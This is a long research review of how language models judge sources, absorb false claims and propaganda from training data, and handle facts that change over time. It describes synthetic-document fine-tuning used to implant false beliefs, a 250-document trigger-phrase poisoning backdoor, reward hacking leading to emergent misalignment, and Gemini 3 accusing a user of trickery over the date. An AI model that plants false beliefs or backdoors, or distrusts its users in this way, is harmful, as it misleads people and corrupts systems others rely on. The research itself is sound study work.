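Wording is often the only clue to a source's reliability. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways. They used only facts that a model got right without the statement, and checked whether the statement made it accept the false answer and reject the true one.

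Some of the results make sense if models treat wording as evidence of whether the speaker knows the facts. Appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while "might be" and "my brother believes" were less persuasive. But talking to the model as if to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so…") and commanding it to remember the claim were among the most persuasive ways to make a false claim, and neither is much evidence that the speaker knows the facts. The model may be going along with what the speaker seems to want, which would also explain why it often followed "Suppose that London is the capital of France."

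It is uncertain how well current models would do on any of these tests. The newest models in the SMeL Test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025 and are now well behind the best, and both 2026 studies used open models from 2024 and 2025. The trends within the tests are mixed. In Du and colleagues' study, larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer false statements, and assistants mostly accepted fewer than base models. In the SMeL Test, the largest Gemma model was hardly better than one about a seventh of its size, though models that reasoned before answering usually did better.

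The difference may come from what the models had already learned. A larger model has learned more firmly that Paris is the capital of France, so it can reject a false claim about this whatever its source. The agencies in the SMeL Test were invented, so the models had learned nothing about them beforehand and could do well only by judging the sources.

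## Propaganda and other consistent falsehoods

Comparing documents helps a model find errors only if some of the documents are right. When thousands of them agree on a falsehood, their agreement misleads the model. A model that swapped the labels "true" and "false" would fit such text equally well, and Krestnikov's small networks mostly showed no preference for correct rules over coherent false ones. A large model has learned far more than those networks, so most falsehoods will conflict with something it already represents. Researchers have tested how well this protects a model, both by writing false documents themselves and by looking for the effects of real propaganda.

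### Implanting a false claim

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* is further training on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including supporting background and likely consequences. A language model then generated ideas for documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news stories, and wrote and revised 40,000 of them. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model tended to bring up the claim when asked about other things.

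The claims differed in how badly they conflicted with what the model had already learned:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after it ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

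Slocum and colleagues also tried two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude wrote to make the claim convincing. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes a model's parameters to link a subject to a new object. For example, it can link the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

### Three tests of belief depth

The first test was whether the model used the false claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. A model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F had to write software for a smart oven and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Both the fine-tuned and the prompted models usually reasoned from the false claim, though less often when it was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one aspect of the story and leaving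 the rest unchanged.

These results depend on another model's judgment of the answers, and the researchers left out any answers that didn't clearly take a side. Even before this training, the model often sided with the false version of the most recent events. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising, so a version in which they hadn't happened seemed more likely.

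Slocum and colleagues' second test was whether the models would still affirm the false claim when challenged. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly continued to affirm the claim, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. The prompted models often abandoned it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to a fine-tuned Qwen model, at least up to about 1,200 tokens, after which its output became repetitive.

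Blatantly false claims held up less well. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

The third test compared the model's activations for implanted claims with those for real knowledge. Implanted claims usually registered as true on standard truth probes, but so did claims that came only from a system prompt. The prompted models gave up those claims easily, so a high reading on a standard probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

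A stricter version implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and fitted probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted claims. These probes detected most of the false claims, even on subjects they hadn't been fitted on, but missed all those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. A probe that detects an implanted claim may not be detecting the model's disbelief in it. One of these probes partly responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

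Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for disbelief more directly. They translated the activations in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. They appeared when the original model processed a false claim. In a model fine-tuned on one false claim, they appeared for other false claims but hardly at all for that one. The training had therefore changed how the model treated that claim, but not false claims in general.

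It may be harder to implant a belief that affects how a model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent the emergent misalignment that can follow when a model learns *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score. A Llama model was trained on about 56,000 documents stating that reward hacking helps developers find and fix those flaws. This was about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for a claim, but it didn't prevent the misalignment. A claim about what a kind of behaviour means may need a different sort of training from a factual claim, such as one about an oven temperature.

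### How an implanted claim spreads

If a model really treats a claim as true, related beliefs should change with it. A smaller experiment measured this in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researcher implanted three false claims and applied a truth probe to 20 likely consequences of each, and to the negations of those consequences. For example, if astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools probably updated their science curricula in 2025. Here is how much the probe's average reading changed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

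| Implanted claim | Model size | The claim | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on baking cakes | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results in mathematics depend on where you are | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

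The claim about the planet is not very informative, because both models already gave it a high reading. The baking advice spread in the smaller model but stayed isolated in the larger one, while the claim about mathematics spread in both. The smaller model's readings for unrelated statements also changed, so some of its apparent spread may have been general disturbance.

Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between obviously true and obviously false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger model. Training on ordinary dialogues didn't narrow the gap, but training on a set of mathematics solutions reduced it to 0.75. The unfamiliarity of the text may therefore explain the change just as well as its falsehood.

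Sutradhar and Roger found a different side effect when they asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and invented places such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on a single false claim became worse at telling the difference, although general training of this kind did not lower their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They may have become worse because the synthetic documents present invented things in the style of factual writing.

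### State media in training data

Real propaganda is less uniform than these documents, but there is far more of it. Waight and colleagues studied its effects in six steps. The first, described earlier, matched Chinese web text to state-coordinated articles and found about 41 matching documents for every page from Chinese Wikipedia.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had learned from such text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. Newer models complete substantially more.

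A model can memorise a phrase without treating it as true, so the next experiment measured how the text changes a model's answers. The researchers made copies of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained each copy on one of three collections: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. They then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other collections had a smaller effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on 64,000 random web pages answered yes, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

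If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. With a model as judge, the difference was larger in more capable models:

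| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party gave similar results. The last step covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries where the press was less free, models described governments more favourably in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the descriptions were slightly more favourable in English.

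The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably even without state influence. The training experiment is better evidence that scripted text has an effect, because it compared scripted articles with other state-controlled news on the same events. But all these tests measured how favourable an answer was, and a favourable answer can be accurate. They are therefore clearer evidence that propaganda can change the attitude a model expresses than that it changes what the model represents as fact.

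### The Pravda network: search or training?

The Pravda network is the best-known case of propaganda supposedly aimed at language models. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The article reports that an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

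*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that figure, partly because NewsGuard counted answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. For the paper, researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used the site to support the claim. Almost all the citations were in response to prompts about obscure details that the mainstream press hadn't covered. The researchers call such a gap a *data void*. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find little except propaganda.

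Two reports fit that explanation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on 3,000 answers that the think tank Demos collected from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference in rates.

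Material that a chatbot finds by live search is only in its prompt, but it can still change the chatbot's answers. When Li and colleagues gave a model articles from a country's state media before asking about territorial disputes, its answers moved towards that country's claims, most of all if the articles were in English. This influence is much easier to remove than what a model has learned in training, because a developer can block a website from search overnight.

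There is less evidence about training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much training text. There were 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Most of them are too recent to be in the training data of the model DFRLab tested, Llama 3.1 405B Base, which ends in December 2023. The test therefore can't show whether Pravda pages have affected what models learn.

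DFRLab found that Llama could continue an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. Llama couldn't do the same for texts from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out. A model that continues an RT article correctly has learned what RT published, and a perfectly informed predictor would continue the article the same way.

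### What limits absorption

Conflict with established facts is the clearest limit on how well a false claim takes hold. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model gave each false claim in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well the claims took hold. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility was a worse predictor.

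A simple calculation shows how far repetition can overcome such a conflict. Suppose that a reader treats n documents as independent, and that each is r times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Then

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ documents} = \text{odds before} \times r^n$$

Even if r is only 1.01, about 1,400 documents are enough to raise the odds of a claim from a million to one against to even. A reader who knew that the documents all had one author would hardly change their mind. Training doesn't work by this formula, but models also need more documents to believe less plausible claims. In the experiments, beliefs usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and further documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious claims.

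It is harder to say what share of a whole corpus a falsehood would need. The 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens, which is one 300,000th the size of Olmo 3's general training text. But they made up half of the fine-tuning text, which came last in training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text reduced the traces that training left in the model, but also affected the false belief.

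Sometimes the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus. DFRLab cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. The corpus had no other examples of what should follow the phrase, so nothing counteracted those documents.

Censorship can also remove competing accounts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives this as a reason for filtering Russian-language text on certain topics. Russian law suppresses alternative views, so most of what remains online reflects one state-endorsed view. When a predictor is trained only on this text, its data looks like agreement.

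Links to facts that contradict a false claim can expose it, but a good propagandist supplies new links that support it. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of a single description taught a model to repeat a claim when asked, while varied documents taught it to use the claim in reasoning about distantly related topics. Consistency between documents also mattered more than realism. It made no difference whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had shown that models can learn to rely on one kind of source more than another, but in their experiment other documents showed which source tag was reliable. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every kind of source made the same claim, and nothing in the training text showed any of them to be wrong.

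### What the four views make of an implanted belief

On the one-world view, fine-tuning has changed an entry in the model's record of the actual world. This explains why the model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related topics, and why claims that conflict with many facts are harder to instil. It doesn't easily explain why the model that calculated with the inverse cube law also recognised it as false, since the model should have used the same record of gravity for both tasks.

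The narrated-worlds view explains that case better. The model works within the world of the new documents when given a physics problem, and returns to the ordinary world when asked to find errors. A plausible claim becomes part of the default world. Sutradhar and Roger provide further support. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating the fact. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new facts placed in the tag, without mentioning the prompt, in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It had apparently learned to let a line of text set the facts of a conversation. However, these beliefs held up less well under challenge than beliefs implanted by ordinary fine-tuning, so a prompted world still differs from a learned default.

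If models represent writers, an implanted belief is the shared opinion of thousands of apparent authors, and the assistant adopts it because no persona in the documents disagrees. This view also explains why answers about China depend on the language, since people who write in Chinese have read different news from people who write in English. The finding that the apparent credibility of sources made no difference does not support this view.

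A sceptic who thinks models record only what people say would expect them to absorb all of this text, true or not. The sceptic will find it harder to explain the model's answer about the bakery's maintenance budget. Some of the synthetic documents may have spelled out consequences of the hotter oven, but they can't have covered every question the researchers asked. To explain the answers, the sceptic has to accept that the model combines statements about oven temperatures with what it has learned about wear and costs, and that begins to look like a model of baking.

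Training on scripted Chinese news should change a model's answers equally in every language if the model keeps a single record of the facts, and only in Chinese if it keeps a table of Chinese phrases. The results of Waight and colleagues fell between these two predictions. The effect was strongest in Chinese, carried over most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese, and also appeared in English.

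## Facts that change with time, learned from undated text

Two news reports may disagree about who holds a border town because one is propaganda, or because they appeared a year apart. A *time-indexed fact* is a statement whose truth depends on the date, such as who holds an office or which club a footballer plays for. Documents can contradict each other about such a fact and all be correct when written. For example, Australia's government sat in Melbourne in 1920 and later moved to Canberra, so a 1920 newspaper and a modern encyclopaedia give different locations for it.

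Methods that judge sources by how well they agree with each other would misjudge those that report a recent change. The first newspaper to report an election result disagrees with nearly everything written before it, so a predictor that ignored dates would rate it unreliable. To avoid this, the predictor has to treat the date of a text as a latent variable, alongside the writer's reliability.

### An office with three holders

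Suppose A, B and C have held an office in turn, and C holds it now. In the training text, 700 documents name A as the current holder, 250 name B and 50 name C, because A served longest and C has just started. As with the undated text about Melbourne, an ideal predictor averages over the possible dates.

If the prompt contains no clue to the date, the model gives each holder a probability equal to their share of the documents. The most probable answer is the holder two before the current one, even though all 1,000 documents were accurate when written.

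Now suppose the prompt mentions a new tax, which comes up in 2% of the documents from A's term, 8% of those from B's and 80% of those from C's. The weights become 700 × 0.02 = 14 for A, 250 × 0.08 = 20 for B and 50 × 0.8 = 40 for C.

| Clue in the prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| The new tax | 19% | 27% | 54% |
| A date in C's term | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A predictor that ignores dates has 1.08 bits of uncertainty about each mention of the holder, and one given the date has none, so learning to infer dates lowers the training loss. But nothing in training favours C as the answer to an undated question. "Now" refers to the time of writing, and 700 documents use it for A's term. People question a model after its training has ended, and the training loss includes no text from that time.

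### Ageing models and date labels

Researchers first studied what happens to a model as its training text gets older. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that also covered 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other text from those two years and compared their *perplexity*, which is the cross-entropy loss expressed as a number of equally likely words. The model trained only on the older text had 6% higher perplexity on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap grew over the two years, fastest for names and numbers, and a larger model got worse in the same way.

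Context helped a lot with new words, such as "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on such words was 695 at their first appearance in an article and 76 at their second, provided that the first was still in the model's context window. Assistants that search the web benefit in the same way, although *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that they may not recognise that an answer depends on the date.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, pointed out a problem with facts inside the training period. Undated news says both that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, so a model may end up with little confidence in either. They call this *averaging*. To reduce it, they put a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each training example. They compared this with training on the same news without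 dates, and with training nine separate models, one for each year from 2010 to 2018. All of these were versions of T5, a Google model that fills in blanks. The scores below measure how many words the models' answers shared with the right ones, out of 100:

| Test | No dates | Nine yearly models | One model with date labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing facts, 2010–18 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| Changing facts, 2019–20 | 19.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
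| Blanks in news articles, 2010–18 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Blanks in news articles, 2019–20 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |

The last two columns in effect compare a separate world for each year with one world with a clock. The yearly models had nine times as many parameters in total, yet did slightly worse on facts that usually last several years, such as club membership. They did better on news from their own years, much of which is soon out of date. A single model can also learn patterns that no single year shows, such as the football World Cup taking place every four years. The differences are small, though, and while they help show which design works better, they don't show which one an ordinary model arrives at when its text has no dates.

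Developers have since built both. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a model that has a separate expert network for each period and switches off the experts for periods after the date of the question. On time-sensitive questions, it was about 3% more accurate than ordinary models of similar size. For *SciTBERT* (2026), researchers trained a new model from scratch for each cutoff year, each with its own vocabulary, so that nothing written later could influence it.

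The effect of missing later text is clear in such models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which a series of them completed a list of US presidents. Each model was apparently trained only on text from before the election in question, and they got none of five winners right. For 2000, 2008 and 2024, they named the outgoing president.

### Why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff

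Developers usually state a cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a particular source may stop much earlier. They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, collected monthly versions of each from April 2016 to April 2023, and found the month whose versions a model predicted best. They call this month the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

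Models trained on the Pile, which includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020. Models trained on RedPajama had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, even though their training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

One reason is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawl from 2023 picks up copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier. Software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023, so outdated versions outnumber the current one, as with the three office-holders.

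The gap seems to be wider in some later models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text ends in December 2023, and found an effective cutoff of May 2019. The test itself accounts for a few months of that gap, because the monthly versions stop in April 2023. An effective cutoff also shows only which wording a model predicts best, and a model could have memorized an old article almost completely and still represent it as out of date.

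### Tuning a model to a chosen year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested which year's facts a model gives when nobody mentions a date. They wrote about 20,000 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMA 2's training text ends in September 2022, but its answers best matched those of 2019.

They then tried to move the model to 2022. One way was a prompt that named the year and gave five examples with answers from that year. The other was to fine-tune the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of any date. Here are the scores of the 70-billion-parameter model on other questions, again by shared words:

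| | Compared with the 2022 answer | Compared with whichever year's answer fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

The model became better at giving the answer from 2022, but the second column hardly changed, so it was no better at giving an answer that had been right at some time. It can't have learned the 2022 answers from the fine-tuning questions, which came from different Wikipedia pages, and the improvement was no larger on test questions that resembled them. Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't move the model to a recent year. When Zhao and colleagues tuned it to 2010 instead of 2022, its score for 2010 rose to 2.8 times the original.

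This is good evidence that the model's answers are linked by period, because learning the 2022 answers to some questions led it to give the 2022 answers to others. But the links are weak, since even after tuning, the score for 2022 was only half as high as the score for the best-fitting year. The easiest year to tune to was 2019, probably because people had written less about 2022 by the time the training text ended.

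### A model with several clocks

If a model has a single internal estimate of the current year, every test of that estimate should give roughly the same answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two such tests, one that asks for the current year directly and one that uses verb tense. In the tense test, a base model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The first year for which "was" is no longer more probable than "will" shows where the model places the present. Across 13 base models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training text.

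Together with the Wikipedia method, these give quite different dates for one model, Olmo 2 7B:

| Measure | Date |
|---|---|
| End of the training text | December 2023 |
| Wikipedia versions it predicts best | September 2018 |
| Change of verb tense | 2024 |
| Year the base model names | 2016 on average |
| Year it names after fine-tuning as an assistant | 2023 |

The base model's average of 2016 means little, because it gave different years for different prompts and put only about 6% of its probability on each. This is unsurprising for a text predictor trained on documents from many years. Fine-tuning the model as an assistant made its answer stable. When the researchers added a constant to every year in the fine-tuning text, the stated year moved by about the same amount.

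Verb tense was much harder to change than the stated year. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 assistant, fine-tuned with the current year in its system prompt, gave that year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tense changed to match in only 1.7%. After training on text with all years moved 200 years ahead, another copy gave the year as 2223 but still used the future tense for anything after about 2022. Editing the model's parameters could change the stated year or the tense, but no single edit changed both.

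Some larger models did better. With a date in its prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 always named the right year and shifted its tense correctly in 53% of cases. No other model got above 40% on tense, and size alone didn't predict which models did well.

Word counts may partly explain the tense result. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often phrases like "In 2019 there was" appeared in samples of Olmo 2's training text. The counts put the present at 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second, while the 7-billion-parameter model's choice of tense put it at 2022 and 2024. But the model hasn't just memorised a tense for each year. When the researchers copied its activations along a single direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the tense usually changed to match. So the model sorts years into past and future on a common scale, though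 it doesn't adjust that scale when somebody tells it the date.

### Components that respond to dates

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that pick the right fact for a given year. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, examined *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each of three models, they identified one or two heads that mattered for facts with a year attached, such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", but not for timeless ones. They then switched these heads off:

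| Model | Year-specific facts | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Without the heads, the models often named somebody who had held the office in a different year. The heads also responded to indirect dates, such as "the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". But the models kept most of their performance on year-specific facts without the heads, so the heads can't be the only way a date affects the answer.

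Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, found more of these routes in Gemma 2 2B. They used transcoders, which imitate part of the network but split its activity into many features that are easier to interpret individually. Thirty-one features were active for every year they tested, while others responded only to particular years. A third group responded to the people and events of a period even when the text contained no date, including one feature for language about the coronavirus pandemic. A predictor would need features like those in the third group to use clues such as the new tax in the example above.

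When Govindan and colleagues reversed the activity of the 31 shared features, the model went from slightly preferring answers with an explicit year to slightly preferring relative ones, such as "most recently". Reversing 31 random features made almost no difference. The features for events were less clear in Llama 3.2 1B, so some models may not organise time this way.

### When the model learned a fact

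A model might also tell old facts from new ones by when it learned them. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger tested this in *Fresh in memory* (2025) using random aliases for famous people, as in the experiment with source tags. They divided 16,000 people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. The average activations for the six groups then lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't been fitted on. After some extra training, the model itself could identify the training stage an alias came from with about 80% accuracy.

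The signal mostly reflects how recently the model last saw something. When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier group, that group moved to the recent end of the line. More training on a group also moved that group in the same direction. After 30 more passes through all six groups in mixed order, the probe was still right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the model's confidence or in the overall size of its activations didn't fully explain the signal.

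This signal records training order, which may differ from the order in which the texts were written. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a newspaper from 1920 may come after a web page from 2024. The signal could help a model prefer C to A only if the documents about C came later in training, as they would if a developer updated an existing model with recent news. Even then, the model would have to learn that text seen later in training is usually more current.

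### Models of a single era

One way to avoid mixing periods is to leave out everything written after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To measure how unpredictable later events were for the model, they calculated its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

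Even this model has learned some facts from after 1930, including details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An earlier version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old books may have modern introductions. Post-training also introduced modern habits, because they used Claude to judge the model's answers. At one stage, a smaller version started to write in the style of internet lists.

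In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this last problem by restricting the answers in their assistant training to words from historical documents. Similar models now exist for other languages, including one for Polish text from before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026).

Much of what a model learns doesn't depend on the era of its training text. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The two did similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. The twin answered more knowledge questions correctly, but about half of its advantage disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. After seeing examples of Python code, Talkie could even write very simple programs. In one case, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that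 decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Ordinary models can also behave as if they belonged to another period. The model that learned archaic bird names and then gave the United States 38 states apparently inferred a whole era from one kind of clue. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they gave to suitable answers, but commercial models did better when they had to write the answers themselves. None was fully convincing. A general model probably gives some of its probability to what people would say in later periods. The commercial models' advantage in writing may have little to do with history, because such models are usually much larger and have had far more training as assistants.

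### Assistants that disbelieve the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training text ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Its replies rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could look up the date, its replies included an apology and, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a claim to be suffering from "temporal shock". Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions other users who had tried to convince models of facts such as who a country's leader was.

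A newsletter writer describes a similar experience in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction article about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model concluded that it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025.

A text predictor can reasonably treat a report of events after its training text ends as fiction. If the text ends in 2024, every document in it that describes events of late 2025 is a forecast, a plan or fiction. A true report from that time looks most like the fiction, since forecasts seldom describe events in the past tense. Post-training may strengthen this tendency, because many of the situations developers use in it are invented.

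The inference is wrong for an assistant, because people use an assistant only after its training text ends. Suppose the text ends in December 2024, the developer releases the model 11 months later, and people use it evenly over the following year. The average question then arrives in May 2026, 17 months after the text ends. An assistant that isn't told the date should therefore guess one well after its latest documents, and treat an unfamiliar president or product as a sign that time has passed.

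Many developers put the date in the system prompt, which handles the simplest cases. But an assistant that knows the date may still lack current facts, and outdated text in the prompt can also mislead it. *MINED* (2025), a test of models that handle both images and text, found that context from the wrong period lowered accuracy, especially when it came from the past. Newer and larger models were less affected, though the best one tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still failed to recall about 15% of the time-sensitive facts.

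### One world with a clock, or a world for each period

Storing one record with dated changes takes less space than storing a separate record for each year. Suppose that a model stores 10,000 facts, of which 100 change each year. Separate records for 20 years would take 200,000 entries, whereas the single record would take 10,000 + 19 × 100, or 11,900. A defender of separate worlds can reply that the worlds share a common core, which needs to be stored only once, as with the novels that each move one town on a shared map.

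The tuning experiment is compatible with both accounts, because fine-tuning on answers from 2022 could have either changed the year the model treats as the present or switched it to a separate world for 2022. The attention heads are also compatible with both, since a model with a separate world for each period would still need a component that detects the date and selects a world.

A clock should let a model carry facts from one year to the next. If the model learns that a bridge opened in 2012, it should represent the bridge as present in 2015 but not in 2010, without reading about either year. A model with unconnected periods would have to learn about the bridge separately for each. None of these experiments tested that directly, but Park and colleagues found a related pattern. The models were most likely to name the wrong South Korean president around the years when the office changed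 hands. A clock that the model reads imprecisely would produce such errors, whereas with unconnected periods a transition year such as 2003 should be no harder than 2005. However, news from a transition year names both the outgoing and the incoming president, so the text itself could also have caused the errors.

The results on verb tense are a problem for both views. A model that had set its only clock to 1988, or moved into the world of 1988, should say that there *will* be an election in 2005. Most of the models van Adrichem and colleagues tested changed the year in their answers but not the tense. This fits better with the view that models learn separate habits, some of which share information about dates. A sceptic who thinks models record only what people say would expect this result, but would have to explain why tuning on one set of questions changes the year of the answers to others.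 The sceptic would have to say that texts can be similar in period even when neither mentions it.
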